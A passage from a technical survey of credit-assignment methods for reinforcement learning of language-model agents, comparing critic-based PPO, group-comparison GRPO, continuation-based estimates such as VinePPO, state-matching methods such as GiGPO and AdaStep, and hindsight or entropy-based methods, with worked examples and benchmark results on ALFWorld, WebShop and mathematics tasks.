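The true advantages penalise the mistake mildly and reward the recovery. The group comparison rewards both, which looks like what the Kimi Team want, but only in trajectories that succeed. With a baseline of 0.4, the average credit over many trajectories is 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1 for the wrong page and 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5 for the right one. The gap of 0.4 is the same as between their true advantages of −0.24 and +0.16. As with any baseline, only the gap affects the average update, so leaving out the value model keeps the penalty on the mistake but makes it noisier.

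Two weaker versions of the argument still hold. A real critic can lag behind the policy, and if it has not yet learned that the policy now goes back, it penalises the wrong page too heavily. Updates that are equal on average can also lead to different policies. When a trajectory happens to recover from a mistake, its reward also reinforces the mistake, which may keep the policy making mistakes long enough to practise recovering. Only experiments with and without a value model could show how much that matters.

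### Developers who kept a critic

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu et al., 2025) trained policies of up to 32 billion parameters using ordinary PPO with a critic. Its largest run started from the same base model as one of DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiments and scored higher on three benchmarks with a tenth of the training steps. This shows that a critic can work at this size, but the two runs also differed in other ways, so the critic may not have caused the lead. The team set λ to 1, so the critic served only as a baseline. ByteDance's VAPO reported strong results at the same size with a critic also used for bootstrapping.

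For agents, the ranking of GRPO, RLOO and PPO can change with the size of the policy. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier results on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, GRPO completed 72.8% of the tasks, RLOO 69.7% and PPO 54.4%. With a 7-billion-parameter policy from the same family, PPO completed 80.4%, GRPO 77.6% and RLOO 75.5%. PPO's lead with the larger policy is within the spread between runs, but PPO no longer trails by a wide margin as it did with the smaller one.

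### What the leading open models use in 2026

By mid-2026, the Chinese companies Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM) had the best reputation among researchers for open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. The two companies' published methods differ.

Z.ai returned to using a critic with GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Its earlier models learned with GRPO, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. GLM-5.2 worked on tasks so long that the team split single attempts into pieces, which made them hard to average within a group, so the team switched to PPO. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe SAO, the method Z.ai used for the agent training of this 750-billion-parameter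 model. SemiAnalysis lists SAO among the techniques of the model's successor, GLM-5.3.

SAO samples one attempt per prompt and uses a critic for the baseline and for step-level credit. This is partly to suit asynchronous training, in which some machines generate attempts while others update the policy, without waiting for a whole batch to finish. *GLM-5* (2026) describes such a system for an earlier model in the same series. A group of attempts at the same prompt is complete only when the slowest one ends, and by then the policy is newer than the version that produced the faster ones. With single attempts, each trajectory can go into training as soon as it finishes.

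Hou and colleagues compared SAO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the same rule for discarding tokens whose probabilities had shifted too far.

| Benchmark | GRPO | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME (mathematics) | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 27.0% | 29.8% |

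The curves separated only after about 400 training steps, so a shorter experiment would have shown no difference. Besides using a critic, SAO spread its 128 trajectories per update over 128 prompts, while GRPO spread the same number over 16. To isolate the critic's effect, the team replaced it with the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt, and the score on AIME 2025 fell to 79.8%. SAO's advantage over GRPO on that test also depended on how the critic was trained. When the team trained all of the critic's parameters instead of freezing its attention layers, SAO scored 90.6%, below GRPO.

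Training with one attempt per problem does not require a critic either. *FlashREINFORCE*, by Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA, uses the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline. This ignores the difficulty of each problem, which increases the variance of the credit. If half the problems have a 0.9 chance of success and half have 0.1, the variance is 0.25, compared with 0.09 with an accurate baseline for each problem. Training a 30-billion-parameter model still remained stable for 1,450 updates, even with attempts from policies up to eight versions old.

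Moonshot's published method has no critic. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes the objective of Kimi K2, which subtracts the mean reward for the prompt from each response's reward and penalises movement away from a reference policy that training regularly resets to the current one. Assuming that Kimi K3 uses the same objective would be a guess. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* places K3 first among open-weight models on an independent index, ahead of GLM-5.2. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes how Moonshot trained nine teacher models for K3, covering three domains at three levels of reasoning effort, then distilled them into one. Distillation trains a model to imitate its teachers, so outcome rewards are not the final model's only training signal.

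Two other large Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, kept using group comparison, according to their 2025 reports. DeepSeek kept GRPO for its V3.2 model in December 2025. Alibaba's Qwen team developed *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), which keeps the group baseline but computes the probability ratio for a whole answer instead of for each token.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say that they train their models with reinforcement learning, but they do not publish their methods in comparable detail. Their models are therefore not evidence for or against comparing whole trajectories, because outsiders do not know how these companies compute advantages, whether they train critics and how large those critics are, or whether PRMs or LLM judges score intermediate steps in their main training runs.

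The open models show that group comparison works in very large training runs and that developers find it affordable, but they are weak evidence that finer credit would add nothing. Many teams took up GRPO after seeing DeepSeek-R1 succeed, so their choices were not independent. *Reasoning Curriculum* gives that success as one reason for GRPO's popularity. Teams that pick GRPO are also usually rejecting a critic as large as the policy, along with the memory and tuning it requires. Their choice is little evidence about step-level credit from a source that needs fewer resources or is more accurate. Z.ai had trained earlier models with GRPO but gave it up when its tasks became so long that whole attempts were hard to average.

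## Estimating a step's credit from other attempts

Group comparison uses other attempts to estimate only the value at the start of the problem. Other attempts can also be used to estimate values at later points, as long as several of them pass through the same point. To get several attempts through one point, a developer can restart the policy from the middle of an attempt or search the attempts already collected for matching situations. The credit then comes from real outcomes and needs no auxiliary model. The main source of error is the small number of attempts used to estimate each value.

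### Restarting from the middle

VinePPO keeps PPO's training procedure but replaces the critic with continuation estimates. It first generates a complete solution and splits it into lines of reasoning. At each boundary between lines, it feeds the prompt and the text so far back to the current policy and samples K continuations, each running to a final answer. The average outcome is the estimated value:

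V̂(s) = (1/K) · Σₖ Rₖ

Each line's credit is the value estimate after it minus the value estimate before it, and every token in the line receives that credit. The policy trains only on the original solution, not on the continuations used to estimate values.

The same procedure works for the failed search if the agent can return to each point. With K = 9, it might produce these results:

| Point in the attempt | Successes out of 9 | Estimated credit for the turn just taken | True advantage |
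|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | | |
| After the good search | 5 | +0.11 | +0.2 |
| After picking the wrong page | 1 | −0.44 | −0.45 |
| After the wrong answer | 0 | −0.11 | −0.15 |

The good search gets positive credit even though the attempt failed, which can never happen with a baseline alone. But if one more of the nine continuations after the search had failed, the search would have received zero credit.

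Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, using policies of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters and K = 9. It beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both datasets with both policies. Sampling the continuations made each training step slower. On MATH, a step took 583 seconds with the larger policy, compared with 312 for PPO, and 380 seconds with the smaller one, compared with 80 for PPO. VinePPO needed far fewer steps, however, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took with the larger policy and a third with the smaller one. Solutions had at most 1,024 tokens, which limited the compute needed for continuations.

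The paper attributes VinePPO's lead over PPO to more accurate values, but the two methods also used their values differently. After tuning, PPO ran with λ = 1, so its critic supplied only a baseline, while VinePPO calculated each line's credit as the difference between the values before and after it. Some of the lead may therefore come from crediting each line separately rather than from more accurate values. All methods trained on the same number of solutions, but VinePPO also generated extra continuations to estimate its values. A stricter test would let GRPO use the same extra compute to sample more whole attempts.

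Kazemnejad and colleagues tested PPO's critic more directly by running 256 continuations from each line boundary in a sample of solutions and treating the average as the true value. With the 7-billion-parameter policy on MATH, the share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of that value started low and rose to 65%. The share for VinePPO's estimates stayed between 70% and 90% throughout training. VinePPO averages nine continuations, so it can't produce an estimate within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, since the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9. Its high share therefore implies that most of the points had values close to 0 or 1.

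The critic did worse at ranking steps. For most of training, it picked the best of five possible next lines from the same point about as often as random guessing would. Yet it explained 70 to 90% of the variance in the true values, which counts as well trained by the usual standard. That figure may mostly reflect differences in how hard the problems are.

### How many continuations a value needs

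Each continuation succeeds or fails, so the standard error of an estimated value is

√( V(1 − V) / K )

With K = 4 and a true value of 0.5, this is 0.25. With K = 9 it is still 0.17. Credit is a difference between two such estimates, so both errors enter. For two values near 0.5 that differ by d, the difference equals two standard errors when

K = 8 · V(1 − V) / d²

For d = 0.1 this gives 200 continuations at each point, and even then the measured difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. A solution of ten lines would need about 2,000 continuations. Larger effects need far fewer. In the search example, the good search (0.4 to 0.6) needs 48 continuations at each point, and the wrong page (0.6 to 0.15) needs 8.

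Training can work with imprecise credit for individual steps. The estimates are right on average for any number of continuations, K, so their errors average out over a batch, as the errors of whole-attempt credit do. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared K = 1, 3 and 9 with their smaller policy and found that more continuations gave higher accuracy and faster progress per hour. For the good search, the standard deviation of the credit is 0.49 with two continuations at each end, the same as when comparing whole attempts, and 0.23 with nine.

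Continuations help most where the outcome is no longer in doubt. If the policy always succeeds from a certain line onwards, all the continuations succeed, and every later line gets exactly zero credit, with no noise. Group comparison would give those lines the full credit of a success. Since most lines in a mathematical solution barely change the chance of success, this may explain why such a small K works.

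Sampling error can also create false patterns, because each estimate is added to one step's credit and subtracted from the next. Kazemnejad and colleagues show a correct solution in which two routine lines of algebra receive credits of −0.3 and then +0.4, although they call neither line a real mistake or insight. A single estimate that was too low would produce this pattern. If the true chance of success from a point is 0.8, five or fewer of nine continuations will succeed about 9% of the time.

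### Segments and trees

Estimating values at fewer points requires fewer continuations. *Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO; Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cuts a solution into segments that each contain five uncertain tokens, which are tokens the policy gave a low probability. Values are more likely to change at these tokens. SPO estimates a value at each segment boundary from nine continuations and gives the segment's credit only to its uncertain tokens.

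With a 1.1-billion-parameter policy, SPO reached 56.7% on GSM8K, against 45.7% for GRPO. Continuations explain only part of this gap, because SPO also restricts its updates to uncertain tokens. When Guo and colleagues applied the same restriction to GRPO, its accuracy rose to 53.6% without any continuations. Segment credit added 9.3 points when neither method had the restriction, but 3.1 when both had it. Segments with two uncertain tokens did slightly better than segments with five, while segments with 100 did much worse, so most of the benefit did not require token-level credit.

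For longer solutions, Guo and colleagues arrange the continuations in a tree. The policy writes six openings of a fixed length, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways, which makes 216 complete attempts. A segment's value is the average of the values below it, and its credit is its value minus the average of its siblings. Every segment can also serve as training data, so the method wastes no samples. Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with attempts of up to 4,000 tokens and tested it on 500 MATH problems:

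| Tokens allowed in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO with a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

The advantage over GRPO almost disappears when the model can generate longer responses. Finer-grained credit mainly trained the model to reach answers in fewer tokens and hardly changed the number of problems it could solve.

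Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, avoid extra sampling altogether. Their method, TEMPO, takes an ordinary GRPO group and finds the openings that several attempts share word for word. The value of an opening is the average outcome of the attempts that begin with it, and each token's credit is

[ R − mean(R) + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ) ] / std(R)

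The last two terms in the brackets differ only where attempts diverge, so the credit equals GRPO's everywhere else. Once an attempt has diverged from all the others, its estimated value is its own outcome, and the correction is zero from there to the end. If all the attempts diverge at the first token, that token gets the whole correction, even if the decisive mistake came a thousand tokens later.

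With a 4-billion-parameter policy and six attempts per problem, TEMPO scored 91.0% on MATH against GRPO's 87.6%, and 79.2% against 76.1% on medical exam questions. With a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, it led by 4.6 points on MATH, but in a separate comparison of group sizes from three to nine, it led by 0.5 to 2 points. Tran and colleagues found that the policy improved most slowly on problems whose attempts branched least, which fits the limit just described.

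Trees also work for agents. A continuation that starts at a random turn takes about half as much compute as a full attempt on average, according to *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), although the compute still grows with the length of the task. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) gives fairly clean evidence that better estimates help. Its method estimated credit from a larger tree of 15 attempts but trained on only eight of them, and pass rates rose on all three benchmarks.

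*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the few attempts in one tree can make an unreliable baseline, so it also compares attempts across all the trees for the same prompt. Comparisons within a tree also often show no difference. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a tree method tried several actions at each branching point in ScienceWorld, a text-based set of virtual science experiments. At 82% of those points, every action led to the same final return.

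### Finding states that recur

GiGPO, from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), needs no restarts. It samples a group of attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, and then looks for moments when the environment was in the same state, such as the same web page. It compares what happened after each visit:

A_step = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

The mean and standard deviation are computed over all visits to that state, and Rᵢ is the final reward multiplied by 0.95 for each remaining step, so quicker successes give a higher Rᵢ. GiGPO adds this step credit to the attempt's ordinary GRPO credit.

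Suppose the search agent makes eight attempts. Five use the good query and reach the same results page. Three of those pick the right page and succeed, and the other two pick the wrong one and fail. The remaining three attempts use a worse query and fail. Leaving out discounting and scaling, the average return at the results page is 0.6, so picking the right page gets +0.4 and picking the wrong one gets −0.6. The true advantages are +0.3 and −0.45.

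GiGPO uses the group average at a recurring state as a baseline, so, like PPO at λ = 1, it cannot give positive credit to any step of a failed attempt. In the example, the good query gets −0.375 in both failed attempts that used it.

RTMC (Rollout-Tree Monte Carlo) averages over actions first. *Back to the Definition* (2026) gives its formula as

Â(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − V̂(s)

where Q̂ is the average return of the visits that took action a, and V̂ the average of all visits to the state. The good query now gets 0.6 − 0.375 = +0.225 in all five attempts that used it, including the two failures. *Back to the Definition* nevertheless argues that RTMC is essentially equivalent to GiGPO, and the example bears this out. GiGPO's credits for the query, +0.625 three times and −0.375 twice, also average +0.225. If the agent wrote exactly the same text each time, the total updates would be the same. They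 differ when the agent reasons differently before taking the same action, because the credits then fall on different words.

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) merges identical states from all the attempts into a graph and passes success backwards along its edges. A state's value is the discounted average of the values of the states that followed it. A failed attempt can therefore receive credit for reaching a state from which another attempt succeeded. The method bootstraps from a table of observed outcomes instead of a critic. Its derivation assumes that transitions are deterministic and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. Zhu and colleagues report gains of up to 24.6 points over GRPO on ALFWorld.

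GiGPO's own gains over GRPO are also large. In the results that Du and colleagues collect, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy completed 86.7% of ALFWorld tasks when trained with GiGPO and 72.8% when trained with GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rates were 65.0% with GiGPO and 56.8% with GRPO.

However, two visits to the same state may not be equivalent. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) describes an ALFWorld task in which the agent stood empty-handed at the same countertop both before and after moving the target object. The remaining work differs between the two visits even though the observations match. A method that groups these visits credits or blames the agent's choice there for progress made earlier.

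HGPO, from *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), addresses this by forming several groups for each step, ranging from visits that share only the current state to visits that also share the preceding steps, and combining the resulting credits. Groups with more shared history give fairer comparisons, but they contain fewer visits, so their credit estimates are noisier.

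### How much to trust a small group

GiGPO gives step credit the same weight at every state, although comparing attempts is much more informative at some states than at others. In one WebShop task, two attempts correctly selected the three-meat flavour on the same product page. One completed the purchase in 8 steps, while the other visited more pages and took 23. GiGPO gave the same correct click +3.33 in the first attempt and −1.51 in the second. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a separate weight for each state to reduce such errors.

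Consider a state with N visits. Let Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R) be the step credit of visit i before any scaling, and A*ᵢ = Q(s, aᵢ) − V(s) the true advantage of its action. AdaStep looks for the weight w that brings wA closest to A* on average, by minimising E[(wA − A*)²]. This is a quadratic in w, and setting its derivative to zero gives

w* = E[A · A*] / E[A²]

The true advantage is unknown, so the derivation needs an assumption to go further. It treats the pairs of action and return at a state as independent draws from one distribution. Given the action of visit i, its own return then averages Q(s, aᵢ), while the other returns average V(s). Since the group mean includes the visit's own return, A averages (N − 1)/N times A*. Multiplying by A* and averaging over actions gives the numerator, and adding up the variances of the independent returns gives the denominator:

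E[A · A*] = (N − 1)/N · Var(Q)

E[A²] = (N − 1)/N · Var(R)

The common factor cancels. The total variance of the returns is the variance between actions plus the average variance within an action, so the weight has two equal forms:

w* = Var(Q) / Var(R) = 1 − E[Var(R | s, a)] / Var(R)

The weight is the share of the variation in returns that the choice of action explains. The second form needs only the observed returns. When the search agent chooses between a right page with value 0.9 and a wrong one with value 0.15, Var(Q) is 0.135 and Var(R) is 0.24, so the weight is 0.56. If half of its queries lead to a value of 0.6 and half to 0.2, the weight for the choice of query is 0.17, because most of the variation in returns arises after the query.

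AdaStep gives all visits to a state the same weight, so it doesn't change the ranking of actions in that state. It changes how much the step credit counts relative to the whole attempt's credit. In the shopping example, the credits for the correct click become +1.07 and +0.35.

The independence assumption fails if one attempt visits a state twice, or if earlier progress differs between visits. The estimated weight can also be too high in small groups. AdaStep estimates a weight only if the group contains at least two different actions and at least two visits for each. If there are exactly two actions with two visits each and the choice between them makes no difference, the correct weight is 0, but the estimate averages 1/3 because some of the random variation looks like a difference between actions. Groups too small for an estimate keep GiGPO's weight of 1. In tests on WebShop and ALFWorld,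 keeping the weight at 1 worked better than dropping these groups' step credit or using the average weight.

Wang and colleagues trained each method three times with different random seeds. These are the success rates for a 4-billion-parameter policy, with ALFWorld tasks of the kinds seen in training:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 70.4% | 43.0% |
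| GiGPO | 88.0% | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| HGPO | 91.9% | 76.4% | 47.6% |
| AdaStep | 93.0% | 80.3% | 48.7% |

AdaStep also beat GiGPO by 0.5 to 9.4 points on all three benchmarks with policies of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. It added about 1% to the time spent computing credit. On past WebShop data, its weights reduced squared error by about a third, measured against credits estimated from held-out visits.

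The same experiments show that gains from step credit vary. With the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, GiGPO only tied GRPO on ALFWorld, at 71.1%, and HGPO scored 21 points below GiGPO on WebShop. The experiments are poor evidence against critics, because their 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO completed only 43.2% of ALFWorld tasks, while the same model trained with PPO reached 80.4% in the results Du and colleagues collect. The tasks are also easy by current standards. GLM-5.2 completed 96.4% of the ALFWorld tasks without training on them, and the ScienceWorld test used only eight simple kinds of task.

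### What the environment has to allow

GiGPO, HGPO and AdaStep work well on these benchmarks partly because the environments describe their states in fixed text that recurs exactly. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches states by exact string equality, even in AppWorld, where the observations are the outputs and error messages of programs. Such matches become rare in open-ended work, because an agent that edits code or writes its own search queries seldom produces the same text twice, and each difference leads to further differences. After the shared start, most states may then be visited only once, which leaves GiGPO with only GRPO's credit.

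Looser matching can recover some comparisons, but the looser the match, the more the comparison mixes the effect of an action with differences in the situation. *STAPO* (2026) groups free-text observations by similarity. *Self-Credit* (2026) trains agents for open-ended search, where the text of tool calls rarely repeats across attempts, so it treats two searches as the same action if they return the same set of documents. It needs different rules for a browsing tool whose link numbers change between attempts. Wang and colleagues leave open how to define such groups for open-ended environments without making AdaStep's weight unreliable.

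Restarts avoid the matching problem because every continuation begins at the same point. This is easy for pure text, where the text so far is the entire state. For an agent, the developer must also restore the environment, including files, running programs, databases and anything else that affects what happens next. Developers can save and copy a sandboxed computer, but they cannot unsend an email or return a live website to its earlier state.

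Agents can benefit from exact restarts where these are possible. Du and colleagues have an agent make several attempts of a few turns each from a chosen starting point. They merge the attempts that took the same actions, then sample at least two continuations from each distinct endpoint. The average outcome of these continuations determines the credit for the turns that led to the endpoint. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, their method completed 90.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 80.2% of WebShop tasks, ahead of GiGPO on both. Better credit explains only part of the lead, because the method also used successful reference attempts and began training near their ends, where tasks are easiest.

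When restarts take too much compute to repeat at every update, developers can run continuations once and use the results to label training data for a PRM. The PRM then predicts values without further sampling, but this reintroduces an auxiliary model and its errors.

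## Estimating a step's credit from the policy's own probabilities

Several methods estimate step credit from the probabilities a language model assigns to the tokens it writes, which training already stores to compute the update. This doesn't require training an evaluator, restarting the policy to collect extra samples, or matching attempts at states that recur.

### Working backwards from success

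Suppose 100 attempts pass through the same point and 30 of them succeed. The policy takes a certain action in 20 of the 100 attempts, and 15 of those 20 succeed. The action's success rate is therefore 15/20 = 0.75, compared with an average of 0.3. We can reach the same conclusion by comparing how common the action is among the successes (15/30 = 0.5) with how common it is overall (20/100 = 0.2).

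Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, built a family of methods on this comparison. Let h(a | s) be the probability of action a among the successful attempts from state s. For an outcome of success or failure, Bayes' rule gives

h(a | s) = π(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

and rearranging it gives the action value:

Q(s, a) = V(s) · h(a | s) / π(a | s)

In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.5/0.2 = 0.75, so the advantage is 0.45. A ratio h/π of 1 means the action made no difference to the chance of success.

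Harutyunyan and colleagues also derive a version that does not need V. An attempt that took action a and ended with reward R gives the action a credit of

(1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s)) · R

The action in the example gets a credit of +0.6 when the attempt succeeds and 0 when it fails. Since 75% of the attempts that take it succeed, its credit averages 0.45, which equals its advantage. The other actions have a combined probability of 0.8 overall but 0.5 among successes, so taking one of them in a successful attempt gives that action a credit of −0.6. Unlike R − V(s), hindsight credit can be negative in a successful attempt. Its standard deviation in this example is also 40% smaller than that of R − V(s). However, the policy learns nothing from failed attempts, and an action that is very rare among successes can get a very large negative credit.

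The difficulty is finding h. The original method trains a model to predict the action from the state and the outcome, so it replaces the critic with another auxiliary model. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning these probabilities from limited data as an open question. This is even harder for a language model, whose action can be any piece of text.

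### Telling the policy how the attempt ended

A language model can condition on an outcome if the outcome is in its prompt. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this in a method called HCAPO, described in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. After a successful attempt, they add the outcome to the prompt and have the policy compute the probability of each action it took. The policy only scores existing text at this stage, although Zhang describes HCAPO as generating alternative continuations. An LLM judge, unlike HCAPO, writes an assessment.

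For an action made of n tokens y₁ to yₙ, the score is

score(aₜ) = exp( (1/5n) · Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | y₁…yⱼ₋₁, sₜ, outcome) )

HCAPO divides this score by the average across the trajectory's actions and limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. It multiplies the discounted reward by this ratio, normalises the product over the group to get a hindsight credit, and adds that to the ordinary GRPO credit. In successful trajectories, it sets negative hindsight credits to zero.

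This ratio differs from h/π because HCAPO's denominator is an average over different actions, rather than the probability of the same action without the outcome in the prompt. Suppose a trajectory has two one-token actions. A routine action has a probability of 0.95 with or without the outcome, and a decisive one rises from 0.2 to 0.5 when the policy knows the outcome. The correct values of h/π are 1 and 2.5, but HCAPO's formula gives 1.06 and 0.94, so the routine action gets more credit. Tan and colleagues call π intractable because there are so many possible actions. But h/π needs it only for the action the policy wrote, and GRPO's update already uses those tokens' probabilities.

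HCAPO nevertheless beat GRPO by 7.7 to 14.2 points on ALFWorld and WebShop, and it slightly beat GiGPO. As the weight of the hindsight credit increased in steps from 0 to 1, the smaller policy's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 72.8% to 79.7%, 84.4% and then 87.0%. On WebShop, the trained agent needed about 5.8 steps per task, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. These results show that the scores are useful, but not that they measure hindsight. An agent's redundant actions may just be harder to predict than its purposeful ones. Computing the same scores without the outcome in the prompt would test this, but the paper's ablation varies only the weight.

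### A closed form for the hindsight ratio

Zhu and colleagues avoid asking the policy about the outcome. Under GraphHCA's assumptions, Q(s, a) equals V(s′), the value of the single state s′ that the action leads to, so the hindsight ratio becomes

h(a | s) / π(a | s) = V(s′) / V(s)

GraphHCA estimates V(s) and V(s′) from its graph of pooled attempts, raises any estimate below 0.01 to 0.01, and uses log V(s′) − log V(s) as the raw credit. It then standardises this credit across all transitions that leave the same state and adds the result to the GRPO credit.

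Under these assumptions, hindsight credit is the change in the logarithm of the value, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.04 counts as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8. In the failed search, the raw credits are +0.41 for the good search, −1.39 for the wrong page and −2.71 for the wrong answer. The wrong answer gets the most blame, although it lowered the chance of success by only 0.15. Standardising within each state removes most of this distortion, because it compares an action only with others taken from the same state.

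GraphHCA estimates values by counting attempts and does not use token probabilities, so in practice it is closer to GiGPO than to HCAPO. Its computations take about 0.14 seconds per training iteration, while Zhu and colleagues report about 10 seconds for HCAPO's credit assignment.

The table shows success rates from Tan and colleagues' paper in the first two results columns and from Zhu and colleagues' paper in the last two.

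| Task and policy size | GRPO | HCAPO | GRPO | GraphHCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 72.8% | 87.0% | 71.1% | 95.7% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6% | 91.4% | 73.4% | 96.9% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 56.8% | 68.5% | 64.1% | 81.3% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 66.1% | 73.8% | 75.4% | 82.4% |

On WebShop with the larger policy, plain GRPO in the second paper did better than HCAPO in the first. Differences between training set-ups can therefore be as large as the gains from better credit assignment, and we cannot tell from the table how much of GraphHCA's lead over HCAPO comes from its credit rule. A comparison Zhu and colleagues made within one set-up is more informative. When they valued each state by its best observed continuation instead of the average, the smaller policy's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%.

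### Uncertainty as a sign of importance

Other methods use the policy's probabilities to choose which steps to focus on, and compute the credit from outcomes. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first measured how much individual actions affect the reward of an agent that answers questions by searching the web. At each of 294 states, they sampled several actions and let the policy continue from each with its most probable tokens. They defined a state's criticality as the standard deviation of the resulting rewards. Changing the action had almost no effect at more than half of the states, but at about 10% the standard deviation exceeded 0.4.

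Measuring criticality this way takes too many runs to use throughout training, so CARL estimates it from the policy's uncertainty. It samples N actions from a state and computes

H(s) = −(1/N) · Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) · log π(actionᵢ | s)

where nᵢ is the number of tokens in action i. A high H means that the policy gives its own actions low probabilities. CARL starts with several complete attempts and then repeatedly branches from the state that has the fewest sampled actions relative to its H. It averages outcomes up the resulting tree, and an action's credit is the value after it minus the value before it. States with only one sampled action take no part in the update. Shen and colleagues report higher accuracy than GRPO while updating on 72% fewer actions.

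In their measurements, highly critical states tended to have higher entropy (the uncertainty that H estimates). The reported effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.42, means that a randomly chosen critical state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen uncritical one about 71% of the time, ignoring ties. Entropy is therefore a useful filter, but it misses many important choices.

Two cases show how it can fail. Suppose the search agent picks the wrong page 97% of the time because the title matches the name in the question. If the chance of success is still 0.15 after the wrong page and 0.9 after the right one, correcting this habit would raise the average chance of success from 0.17 to 0.9, but the entropy of the choice is only 0.13. Now suppose the agent can phrase a query in ten equally likely ways that all return the same results, so the wording doesn't affect its chance of success. The entropy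 of that choice is 2.3, about 17 times as high.

Every method that learns from the policy's own attempts is slow to correct the confident mistake, because the agent tries the right page only 3% of the time. GRPO would still reinforce the right page when the agent picked it and succeeded. CARL would probably leave that choice out of the update, because it rarely branches from low-entropy states and so would have no second action to compare it with.

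### Mixing two kinds of credit by likelihood

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses uncertainty more cautiously. Its method, GACA, computes both the whole attempt's credit, as in GRPO, and the step credit from matching states, as in GiGPO. It then mixes them with a different weight at each turn:

Aₜ = (1 − λₜ) · A_attempt + λₜ · A_step

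λₜ = min(0.5 + 0.25·cₜ, 1)

Here cₜ is the average negative log-probability per token of the turn's output, divided by the mean of those averages over the trajectory's turns. A typical turn (cₜ = 1) gets a step weight of 0.75, and a turn that is twice as surprising (cₜ = 2) gets 1. Confident mistakes therefore get less step credit, but every turn still contributes to the update. The calculation reuses stored probabilities and adds 0.09 seconds to a training iteration of about 372 seconds.

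The paper compares several ways of choosing the weight, using ALFWorld and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy:

| Step weight | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (whole-attempt credit only) | 85.9% |
| 0.5 at every turn | 93.1% |
| 0.75 at every turn | 92.4% |
| 1 (step credit only) | 84.6% |
| GACA | 96.9% |
| GACA's weights, shuffled within each trajectory | 88.5% |

Mixing the two kinds of credit helps even with a fixed weight. The shuffled weights average about 0.75, yet they scored 3.9 points lower than a fixed weight of 0.75. Either random variation in the weights hurts performance or results vary by several points between training runs. The main result comes from one run, at the checkpoint with the best validation score, so its 3.8-point advantage over the best fixed weight is only suggestive.

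The same paper tests whether uncertain choices matter more. It compares two turns from the same trajectory on each of 32 tasks, sampling new actions at both turns and running continuations from them. Two sampled actions differed 17.9% of the time at the more surprising turn and 10.4% of the time at the other. But the estimated variation in the actions' values was lower at the more surprising turn, 0.171 against 0.250. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.36 to +0.20, so there was no clear evidence that the choice of action mattered more at surprising turns. The paper's theoretical argument does not settle the question either, because it assumes that different actions differ in value by some minimum amount on average.

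This result is compatible with CARL's. Shen and colleagues compared states from 70 different questions, and a hard question may produce both more uncertainty and more varied outcomes. Credit assignment must distinguish steps within one attempt, which GACA compared. However, GACA's test was small, and at 47 of the 64 states all eight sampled actions were the same.

### Tracking the probability of the right answer

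Information gain credits a turn for making the correct answer more probable. According to Zhang, IGPO (Information Gain Policy Optimization) defines a turn's credit as

log P(success | history after the turn) − log P(success | history before it)

and estimates the probability with a learned verifier or the language model itself. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) works with the policy's score for the known answer from the training data. After each turn it computes this score and the resulting gain, which it uses to decide which unfinished attempts to continue.

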